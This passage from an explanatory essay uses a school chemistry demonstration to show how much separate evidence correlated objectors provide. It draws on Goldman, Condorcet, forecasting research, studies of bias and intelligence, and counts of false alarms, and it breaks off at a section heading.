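The model's probabilities assume that people's errors are independent. If all five people made the same error, they would act or hold back together, and the probability of a harmful act would be 16%, the same as for one person. If half of the variation in their errors came from a shared source, it would be about 41%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also weaken the remedies, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% take their opinions from the same guru, so that whatever the guru approves of counts as the majority view. The commenter advises "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", since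 a group that silences its dissenters has fewer separate opinions to combine.

The model also assumes that everyone has the same aims. If the teacher's colleagues agree with him about the risk of a burn but care less about memorable lessons, the fact that he alone wants to go ahead doesn't suggest he has misjudged the risk. Another commenter makes this point about Ellsberg, since many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The teacher may still owe his colleagues or the pupils' parents a say for reasons of fairness rather than accuracy. He also shouldn't be too quick to decide that his objectors have different values, because anyone who wants to ignore objectors can use that excuse.

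Mistakes are less serious when people can undo them. Bostrom and colleagues think a milder form of the unilateralist's curse remains, because people waste effort undoing one another's work and may not notice the harm in time. *Digital minds advocacy* says that freedom to act alone can be beneficial if the possible harm is small and easy to reverse, or if the person who acts bears the downsides while everyone shares the benefits.

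The teacher can't undo a burn or take back a printed magazine, but he can set up the apparatus behind a safety screen in an empty laboratory and light the burner. He would bear nearly all of the remaining risk himself, and all five teachers would learn whether the vapour reaches the flame. His colleagues have a much weaker claim to stop that test.

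## How much separate evidence several objectors provide

The calculation that put the probability of danger at 88% treated the four warnings as independent. But suppose the school's senior chemist read the plan first and told the other three that it frightened her, and they agreed because they trust her about fires. The head teacher hears four objections, although only one person has checked the plan for danger.

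### The guru and his followers

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) gives the best-known argument against simply counting believers. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru gets no further evidence from them. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four people got it from the same source.

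When a second person agrees with the first, the likelihood ratio for the first warning should be multiplied by

P(second agrees | first objects, plan dangerous) / P(second agrees | first objects, plan safe).

A blind follower agrees with the senior chemist whether the plan is dangerous or safe, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of a colleague who agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, if that rate is the same in both cases. Her agreement counts as evidence of danger only if she would have been less likely to agree had the plan been safe.

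She can meet this condition by reading the plan before hearing anyone else's opinion. Goldman also allows for someone who checks another person's reasons for flaws and finds none. Suppose a colleague confirms every correct warning but notices the mistake in half of the false ones. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. If three colleagues check the senior chemist's warning this well, and their oversights are unrelated, the four objections multiply the odds of danger by 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 instead of 256. The proponent's judgment that the plan is safe then lowers the probability of danger to 47%.

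In 2010 Roko came to regret his post after talking to Yudkowsky, so how much extra evidence his regret provides depends on how critically he listened.

Goldman concludes that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, partly because he thinks creationists rely more on their leaders' opinions. But a novice can't reach that conclusion without knowing something about how each group forms its beliefs, and Goldman accepts that novices often don't know this.

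### Whether a follower's trust is evidence

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts may know little about the weather and still be good judges of forecasters. If sensible people who know her record rely on her, that is a reason to trust her more.

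If the head teacher can't tell whether the senior chemist is careful or alarmist, her warning alone raises the probability of danger only to about 15%, as in the earlier calculation. If three colleagues who have worked with her for years defer to her judgment, the head might become almost certain that she is careful, and her warning would then raise the probability to 31%. More colleagues deferring to her could not raise it further, because they are vouching for her and haven't examined the plan.

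*Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) distinguishes a follower's trust in someone from the follower's agreement with them. In its example, Chad concludes that Beth is good at logic and then copies her answer in an exam. His good opinion of Beth is evidence that her answer is right, but once we know about that opinion, his copying adds no further evidence. So the head can count the three colleagues' trust in the senior chemist in her favour, but shouldn't then count their objections as additional evidence.

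In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady, arguing that no principle about dependent beliefs is needed when the people involved are peers. As Barnett describes her argument, either Chad used some judgment in relying on Beth, in which case his agreement adds some evidence, or he merely parroted her, in which case he was less rational than she was. He then wasn't her peer, so the case doesn't test the principle.

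Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people tell it from their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female. The millions are as rational as Dawn and may never have met, but because they all use the same method, their verdicts together provide only as much evidence as one of them would.

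According to Barnett, one person's belief depends completely on another's if someone who knew how both people worked could have predicted the second belief from the first. If all four objectors applied the same published checklist to the plan and made no mistakes, the head has learned only the checklist's result, which any one of them could have provided. This dependence is easy to miss because each objector can truthfully say that she worked alone.

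A verdict can be hard to predict and still add no evidence. Suppose Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer unless the die shows a six, and writes the opposite answer if it does. We can't fully predict his answer from Beth's, but once we know hers, his gives us no more information about the problem. Goldman's fraction correctly gives this result, because the die is equally likely to show a six whether Beth is right or wrong.

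Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be between independent judges. Suppose two students are each right five times in six. We should be 83% confident in an answer from one of them, and 96% confident if both give the same answer independently. If their strengths differ so much that they never make the same mistake, any answer they agree on must be right. Perfectly complementary judges are rare, but the head may still learn more from a chemist and an experienced form tutor than from two chemists.

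### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities. His jury theorem assumes that an odd number of people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and that each person has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with its chance of being right approaching 100%. If the probability is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

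The five teachers each judge 80% of plans correctly. A majority of three such teachers would be right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. Even when people are right only 60% of the time, a majority of 101 of them is right about 98% of the time. But if a popular myth about alcohol fires lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Now suppose that on half of all plans the five teachers take their verdict from the same safety leaflet, which is right 80% of the time, and that they judge the other half independently. Each teacher is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only 87% of the time. Even a very large staff could not be right more than 90% of the time, because on half the plans all of them would repeat the leaflet's mistakes.

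The correlation between their errors in this example is 0.5. A correlation of 0 means their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they always make the same mistakes.

### The effective number of objectors

A simple formula converts a correlation into a number of independent people. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, such as how far the vapour spreads. Their estimates are equally accurate, with an error variance of v, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The error variance of their average is

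v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent estimates of the same accuracy has an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With four people and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 4/2.5, or 1.6. The second person adds 0.33 to the effective number, the third 0.17 and the fourth 0.1. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 2 here, so a group of any size counts for no more than two independent people. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much an additional expert contributes when the experts' judgments are correlated.

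The formula agrees with the method of Clemen and Winkler (1985) in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) explains, Clemen and Winkler looked for the number of independent experts who would leave a decision maker with the same error variance as a group of correlated experts. They described the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide as "remarkably low".

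This changes the five-person calculation a great deal. If the three other objectors merely followed the senior chemist, their warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds of danger are

1/9 × 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/9.

If the four objections amount to one independent warning, the proponent's verdict cancels it, and the probability of danger drops from 88% back to the 10% prior. If the four objectors count as 1.6 people, their combined likelihood ratio is roughly 4 to the power of 1.6, or 9.2. With the proponent's verdict included, the probability of danger is then about 20%. The table repeats this calculation for other correlations, assuming that the proponent's errors are independent of the objectors'.

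| Correlation of errors | Four people count as | Forty people count as | No crowd counts as more than | Probability of danger with four objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | No limit | 88% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.95 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The probabilities are approximate except in the rows for 0 and 1, because the formula is for numerical estimates and the objectors gave yes-or-no verdicts. The same correlation can also arise in different ways. In the leaflet example, the correlation is also 0.5, but four warnings have a likelihood ratio of only 6, and the probability of danger is 14% instead of 20%. Forty unanimous objectors would be slightly weaker evidence than four, with a ratio of 4, because forty people judging separately would almost never all agree, so their unanimity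 would show that they had all used the leaflet.

A correlation of only 0.1 lowers the probability of danger by more than twenty percentage points. A few judges who are less able can therefore be more useful than several experts with the same training. If three student teachers were each right only 70% of the time but made unrelated mistakes, their warnings would have a likelihood ratio of 12.7, compared with 9.2 for the four colleagues whose mistakes are correlated.

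Experts do not always share most of their errors. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined formal exercises in which experts made forecasts that could later be compared with what happened. He found that each expert's accuracy depended only modestly on how accurate the others were. Four colleagues who discussed the plan over lunch may well be more dependent on one another than those experts were.

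### What happens when people hear one another's opinions

Sensible people can end up repeating earlier verdicts without intending to. Suppose teachers who are each right 80% of the time speak in turn, and all of them start out thinking a plan is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The first two call it dangerous. The third reads it and thinks it is safe, but two warnings outweigh her own reading, so she calls it dangerous too. Everyone after her reasons the same way. Economists call this an information cascade, and Coady uses their work on it to explain what Goldman's principle gets right. However many teachers object, the head learns about the plan only from the first two verdicts. For 4% of safe plans, both of those verdicts would be wrong and the entire staff would object.

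In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues tested how hearing other opinions affects groups. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders were recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students were divided into groups of twelve, estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, every member's estimate or neither, depending on the question.

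When students saw one another's answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. Their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy because it came largely from seeing those answers.

Influence can also make a group more accurate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had 1,360 people, in groups of forty, make estimates online, such as the number of sweets in a jar. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own estimate twice. These groups' averages became more accurate, because people whose first estimates were further from the truth tended to revise them more. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of the same central person. Those groups' averages moved towards that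 person's estimate, which helped only when it moved them towards the truth.

The experiments used numerical questions with known answers, so the effects may not be the same size for warnings about danger. But they show why a group's verdict may improve while its members' separate verdicts become less informative. If the four colleagues exchanged views as equals, their shared verdict may be better than any of their first impressions, but it would still be wrong to count it as four independent verdicts. The head could avoid the problem by having each of them write down a verdict before lunch.

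### Who ends up being counted

Even four independent objectors may mislead the head if someone has chosen whom the head hears from. If the proponent showed the plan to four colleagues and all four objected, the calculation for independent warnings applies. If he showed it to forty and only four objected, he has strong evidence that the plan is safe, because about eight of the forty would call a safe plan dangerous. That conclusion assumes that the other thirty-six read the plan and would have spoken up, but some may have kept quiet because the senior chemist writes their references.

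A proponent can also choose his supporters. Suppose he asks up to ten colleagues, stops when one approves and tells the head only about that one. If the plan is dangerous, each colleague has a 20% chance of approving it, so he has an 89% chance of finding a supporter. If it is safe, he is almost certain to find one. This approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 and lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 9%. Approval from a colleague picked at random by the head would have lowered it to 2.7%.

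Someone collecting signatures can do the same in the other direction. Among 200 teachers who judge as well as these five, about 40 would call a safe plan dangerous, and about 160 would call a dangerous plan dangerous. An organiser who stops at 40 signatures can therefore produce the same alarming letter in either case. If readers knew that all 200 had been asked and only 40 were willing to sign, the same 40 names would be a reason to think the plan safe.

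Readers can learn little from a list of names alone, as a dispute about evolution shows. In 2001 the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, began collecting signatures from scientists sceptical of Darwin's theory, and eventually gathered about a thousand. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education responded with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, could sign. More than 1,400 have signed it, although only about 1% of Americans have such a name.

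### Questions that reveal dependence

The head should first ask each objector whether she had heard anyone else's verdict before she read the plan, and whether she read the plan itself or only a description of it. If an objector learned of the danger from the senior chemist, the head can still ask what she did to check. Her objection provides much more separate evidence if she looked up the flash point and tried to prove the chemist wrong than if she agreed because the chemist is usually right.

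We can estimate Goldman's fraction by asking what would have led her to approve the plan. If she can name a change that would have satisfied her, such as a smaller dish or a screen, and has approved plans with that feature, her agreement with the senior chemist probably depends on the plan. If she has never contradicted the senior chemist, she would probably have agreed whatever the plan was.

The head can roughly estimate the correlation between two teachers' errors from how often their past verdicts agreed. Two teachers who are each right about 80% of plans will agree on 68% of them even if their errors are independent, because both are usually right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will agree on 84%. The head can compare the school's records with these figures without knowing which old plans were dangerous, but a handful of plans would be too few to tell 68% from 84%.

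The head should also ask each objector separately for her reasons. If one is worried about vapour, another about refilling a hot dish and another about loose sleeves, they have probably thought about the plan independently, and any one of these dangers could hurt someone. If all four use the same unusual phrase, they probably have a common source. Different reasons are weaker evidence of independent thought if everyone became alarmed first and looked for a justification later, so it matters whether each person thought of her reason before or after she became alarmed.

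Finally, the head should find out how many people were asked, who chose them and what the rest said. If nobody knows, the head can give the plan to a teacher at another school who hasn't heard about the argument, without mentioning that anyone has objected. At a correlation of 0.5, her verdict would add more evidence than the second, third and fourth objectors' verdicts combined.

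## Whether intelligence and standing make a verdict on safety more reliable

The calculation for five people assumed that every teacher judges plans equally well. The proponent may reply that he is cleverer than his colleagues, and someone else may point out that the senior chemist has won a national prize. Both arguments assume that intelligent or distinguished people are better at telling dangerous plans from safe ones. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption, and the results depend heavily on the kind of question and on whether the person has a stake in it.

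### Intelligence and bias

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described common biases to 482 American undergraduates and asked how prone they and the average student were to each. One was anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number. Students who reported higher scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, tended to have a slightly larger blind spot. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

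The *New Yorker* presented a surprising result from West and his colleagues as evidence that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post, points out that the researchers had written that more capable people show less of most biases. The surprising result concerned only how people compare themselves with others.

The students had reported their own test scores, which people may misremember or exaggerate. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, therefore gave short reasoning tests to 653 adults in one experiment and 404 in another. In both, the correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was weak, at 0.20. If we picked two people at random, the abler one would have about a 56% chance of having the larger blind spot.

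The second experiment also measured six biases directly. More able people were less prone to anchoring, to judging a decision by how it turned out, and to accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Ability made no detectable difference to the other three biases, which included self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else.

If abler people were right to think themselves less biased, a larger blind spot for a particular bias should go with less of that bias, but it did in only one case out of six. Mandel and colleagues also suspect that some of the blind spot comes from the way researchers ask about it. Participants have just read that people in general show a bias, so they rate the average person as biased, but the description gives them no information about themselves. If so, the blind spot is partly a reasonable response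 to the question. Either way, a clever proponent's belief that he is less biased than his colleagues is very weak evidence that he is.

Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side, matters more in a dispute about danger. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that intelligence hardly reduces it. In one experiment they described, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. The statistic was true of the Explorer. The gap was as large among students of above-average intelligence as among the rest.

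Some of this gap may reflect values, since an American may care more about deaths at home than abroad. But values don't explain the results of experiments in which people list arguments on both sides of a question. More intelligent people think of more arguments, but the extra ones mostly support what they already believe. A brilliant proponent might therefore list twenty reasons why his demonstration is safe, but hardly more reasons why it isn't than anyone else would.

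Most participants in this research were university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit. But more intelligent people do show less bias when researchers tell them to ignore their own beliefs and judge only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Stanovich and his colleagues think intelligence helps people set their opinions aside once they know they should, but doesn't help them notice that they should. The head teacher could make better use of the proponent's intelligence by asking him to write the strongest case against his own plan.

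### The dispute over motivated numeracy

One experiment suggested that skill with numbers can make people more biased. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested the numerical ability of 1,111 American adults and then gave them a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
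| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75% of the people who used the cream and 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to do harm, even though the largest number in the table makes it look effective. People who scored well on the numerical test were more likely to see this.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In one version the ban appeared to work, and in another it appeared to fail. Both conservatives and liberals were more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among people with low numerical ability and about 45 points among people with high ability. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people do the harder calculation only when they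 dislike the easy answer.

Later researchers have mostly failed to find this pattern. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people's politics affected how they read such tables, but did not find that the effect was larger among the numerate. In emails printed in the statistics blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample differed from his in size and in how much its members varied in politics and numerical skill. The objection is reasonable, because a small or uniform sample can easily miss a difference between groups.

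But *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy article, lists four more studies from 2020 to 2022 that didn't find the effect. One was *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers committed to a method in advance. Another team tried in 2023 to answer the criticisms of earlier replications and didn't find the effect either. The evidence that clever people are especially good at deceiving themselves is now poor, so a proponent shouldn't dismiss his objectors on those grounds. There is also little evidence that cleverness keeps anyone from reading evidence the way they want to.

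### Intelligence and forecasting

Intelligence improves some judgments about uncertain matters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in world politics. The organisers scored every forecast against what happened, and people who did better on intelligence tests were more accurate, with a correlation of roughly 0.2. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in a team also helped. How often people revised their forecasts predicted their accuracy better than their intelligence did.

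This correlation is as weak as the one between ability and the blind spot. It might be stronger in the general population, because nearly all the forecasters were well above average in intelligence.

Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, studied a wider range of ability. In 2025 he reported on people over fifty in England who had estimated their own chances of living to a certain age. He compared their estimates with official life tables, allowing for differences in health and lifestyle. The errors of people in the bottom 2.5% for IQ were more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5%. That large difference is between two extremes, and colleagues on a school's science staff are likely to be much closer in ability.

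These results are compatible with the research on myside bias because a person's errors have two parts, a random part and a lean towards the answer the person wants. Suppose two teachers each design a demonstration and estimate how far the vapour will spread. Both underestimate the distance by 20 cm on average because they want their plans to work. The abler teacher's random errors are typically about 10 cm, and the other's are about 20 cm. Together, the two parts give a typical error of 22 cm for the abler teacher and 28 cm for the other, so intelligence helps even though both teachers have the same bias.

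Now suppose the less able teacher estimates the spread for a plan he has no stake in. His random errors are still 20 cm, but he is no longer biased, so his typical error is 20 cm. He is slightly more accurate than the abler teacher who designed the demonstration.

The forecasters in the tournament had little reason to prefer one answer, and they knew that someone would check their forecasts. The proponent of a plan wants a particular answer and may never find out whether it was right, so his intelligence would be a much better reason to trust him about somebody else's demonstration than about his own. Objectors can also be biased if they fear blame or dislike him.

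### When experience produces expertise

People usually cite an objector's standing rather than an intelligence test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing whether standing makes forecasts about politics and economics more accurate. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on about 28,000 forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on these subjects for a living. They did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. A doctorate or many years' experience made hardly any difference. Specialists did no better in their own area than well-read experts from other areas, though both did better than a group of undergraduates. The more famous forecasters tended to be less accurate.

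How they thought mattered more. Tetlock found that "foxes", his name for people who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, forecast more accurately than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to build a convincing story for whatever they already believed.

Mizrahi's claim that experts do little better than chance rests on results like Tetlock's, but experts in some other fields do much better. Chess masters reliably beat novices, and weather forecasters predict rain well. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that people develop such skill only when outcomes are predictable enough to learn a pattern and feedback on their judgments is quick and accurate. Without these conditions, people can practise for decades and become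 more confident but no more accurate. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

| Judgment | How predictable is the outcome? | When does the judge learn the result? | How much should experience help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess master choosing a move | Very | Within the game | A great deal |
| A forecaster predicting tomorrow's rain | Fairly | The next day | A great deal |
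| A chemist predicting whether a vapour will burn | Very | Within seconds of a test | A great deal |
| A teacher estimating the risk of a rare accident | Partly | After hundreds of lessons, if ever | A little |
| A commentator predicting a country's politics in ten years | Barely | Ten years later, and people may dispute it | Very little |
| Anyone estimating a danger that has no precedent | Often unknown | Perhaps only after the harm | Only as far as it resembles familiar dangers |

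Expertise acquired under good conditions is also narrow. After a glance at a position from a real game, chess masters remember it far better than novices do, but this advantage disappears if the pieces are placed at random. They have learned the patterns of chess rather than improved their memory in general.

Good experts often can't explain how they reach their judgments, because thousands of repetitions have made the process automatic. In one experiment described by Larrick and Feiler, trainee doctors diagnosed skin diseases more accurately if they first read a list of the visible signs, but experienced doctors became less accurate when they used the list. The colleague who expects a fourteen-year-old to lean over the dish may also be unable to explain why. She has seen pupils lean over things every week, so she has had plenty of feedback about whether they do it, but much less about how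 often it leads to a burn.

Even a few hundred lessons without an accident are only weak evidence that a demonstration is safe. Suppose one method burns a pupil once in 500 lessons on average, and another once in 250. A teacher has a 67% chance of getting through 200 lessons without an accident using the safer method and a 45% chance using the other, so a clean record favours the safer method by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. He may feel that long experience has proved his method safe, but he would probably feel much the same after 200 accident-free lessons with twice the risk.

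A danger that nobody has met before is even harder to judge, for the objectors as well as the proponent. A tournament has asked forecasters and specialists about catastrophic risks, but most of its questions won't have answers for decades. Expertise still helps with the parts of a new danger that resemble something familiar. If the teacher invents a demonstration with an unusual fuel, a chemist can predict how the fuel burns, and an experienced form tutor can predict where the pupils will stand. Neither has practised predicting what happens when the two combine. The head should give each of them a good deal of weight on their own part and much less on the whole.

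### Experts outside their own field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962. In 1970 Pauling published a book arguing that people could prevent colds by taking large daily doses of vitamin C. He later claimed, with the surgeon Ewan Cameron, that vitamin C greatly prolonged the lives of patients with advanced cancer.

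In 2013 Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker pooled the results of trials in which people took vitamin C regularly. Among more than 10,000 members of the general public, it reduced the risk of catching a cold by only about 3%, which could have been due to chance. It shortened adults' colds by about 8%, and it halved the risk of catching one among small groups of marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under severe physical stress. Pauling's claim about colds was therefore partly right, but it was wrong for most people.

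Pauling was further off about cancer. He and Cameron had compared patients given vitamin C with the records of earlier patients, who could easily have differed in other ways. When doctors at the Mayo Clinic randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a dummy pill, the vitamin didn't help. Pauling objected that most of those patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have stopped the vitamin from working. The clinic ran another trial on patients who hadn't had chemotherapy and again found no benefit. Pauling knew an exceptional amount about molecules, but the question required skill in comparing groups of patients.

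This case shows that a scientist capable of first-rate work in one field can make basic mistakes in a neighbouring one and defend them for years, though one case can't show how often this happens to eminent scientists. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that outsiders to a field are usually much less reliable than its specialists and may not know enough to notice. Outsiders sometimes have skills the field needs, or see that the whole field has gone wrong. But Levy thinks we should want clear signs of this, such as a poor record across the entire field, before siding with an outsider.

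Ballantyne doesn't want experts to stay silent about everything outside their training, because many important questions involve several fields at once. Whether the demonstration is safe is one of them. The proponent may be trespassing too, since he has to be right about both the vapour and the pupils to justify calling the plan safe.

### Whether outsiders can tell whom to trust

The head teacher still has to choose whom to believe. Goldman, who gave the example of the guru and his followers, also proposed five tests for an outsider facing conflicting experts. The outsider can ask who argues better, which side other experts support, how each expert is rated by qualified assessors, whose interests might bias them, and who has been right before. Levy thinks the tests are sensible but argues that applying them takes expertise, so outsiders can't do it reliably in the disputes where they most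 need help.

An outsider who listens to a debate may only learn who is better at debating. To judge what the number of experts on each side shows, the outsider must know whether they reached their views independently, but some dependence is healthy in science. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory without having tested most of it herself, and only a specialist can tell when such reliance becomes excessive. Motives are just as hard to compare. Climate sceptics have sometimes taken money from industry, but they reply that climate scientists need grants.

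A record of success can be hard to judge, even though it seems relatively objective. Levy notes that experts still disagree about whether the 2008 recession increased or reduced deaths overall, although deaths are among the easiest things to count. A customer at a garage can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, a head who cancels the demonstration never learns whether the warning was right.

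Credentials are the easiest sign of expertise to check, so organised campaigns seek out people who have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, willingly helped industry-backed campaigns cast doubt on scientific findings. Suppose 90% of real experts on a subject have a doctorate in it, compared with 30% of people who only appear to be experts. A doctorate then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of real expertise. If a campaign recruits only people with doctorates, the ratio for its speakers falls to 0.9, and a doctorate is useless as evidence that they are real experts.

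Credentials can fail to settle a question of safety even when everyone is sincere, as in the public dispute over the risks of artificial intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun dismissed such fears as nonsense in 2024. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and which appeared in February 2026, still described wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Trusting Turing Award winners therefore doesn't settle the question. The three men won for technical work, and none of them can have a long record of correctly predicting whether a new technology will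 escape human control.

Levy concludes that people mostly use Goldman's tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the main scientific academies will trust the experts they endorse, while someone who trusts other institutions will check credentials just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusion. He would rather make reliable sources easier to recognise, as trade associations and food laws once did for customers who couldn't judge a stranger's goods.

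His argument is strongest for long public disputes, because outsiders have usually settled the ones that tests can clearly resolve. It applies much less to a school, where nobody has planted false experts among the chemistry teachers and the head can find out who has run flame demonstrations, who designed the plan and who has approved similar ones. The head can also ask each of them to predict something they can test by Friday, such as how far the vapour will spread in ten minutes, and then measure it. The results would be better evidence of who understands the vapour than degrees or confidence, but weak evidence of who understands the pupils.

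## How often warnings and assurances of safety have been right

If nobody can measure the vapour before Friday, the head teacher could ask how often warnings of danger, and assurances like the proponent's, have been right. If nine in ten warnings had been false alarms, four more would be easier to ignore. Researchers have made two serious attempts to count the warnings, and at first sight their results contradict each other.

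### Two counts of false alarms

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public warnings about technology and health, on subjects such as fluoridated water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. Edward Lawless had earlier identified them as public controversies of 1948 to 1971. Mazur used old cases because scientists had had 30 to 50 years to find out who was right. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

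He then looked for signs that people could have used at the time to tell which warnings were true. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if the news was already full of health scares. This may be because one scare prompts the next, so that later warnings partly repeat the first. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had promoted heavily were true about as often as the rest.

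Suppose that 15 of the 31 warnings came from scientists and 12 of those were true, while 6 of the other 16 were true. These figures are invented to show how much a warning's source might matter, but they fit Mazur's totals. A scientific source would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, and any other source a ratio of about 0.43. These ratios would be useful evidence, but not enough to decide whether a particular warning was true. Anyone who searches 31 cases for patterns will also find some that arose by chance, so these signs need testing on newer warnings.

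A review of the book in the magazine *Resources* points out that the most influential warning of the period had both marks of a false alarm. The warning was Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which attacked the pesticide DDT, and DDT did turn out to harm wildlife. Carson wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered recent alarms, including a false one over cranberries treated with weedkiller and a true one over the drug thalidomide.

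*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested a common complaint about the precautionary principle, that it leads to needless regulation. The principle holds that authorities should act against a serious suspected danger before anyone has proved it. The researchers searched books and articles and interviewed experts for examples of false alarms. They found 88 claimed examples and accepted only four as genuine false alarms.

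*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, describes four false alarms, including these three. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a process that doesn't occur in people. American regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs and proved safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected a plant disease to destroy much of the corn harvest and decided that farmers should plant extra, but the disease did far less damage than it had the year before.

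The fourth case was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one soldier died. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths.

Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was a mistake. New flu strains had always led to major epidemics, and this one could have killed millions. A precaution can therefore be justified even if the alarm proves false, just as a driver who wears a seat belt and doesn't crash has not made an error. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. A few officials discussed this during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. The full committee never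 properly considered the suggestion, although it might have avoided most of the harm.

### Why one count found thirteen and the other four

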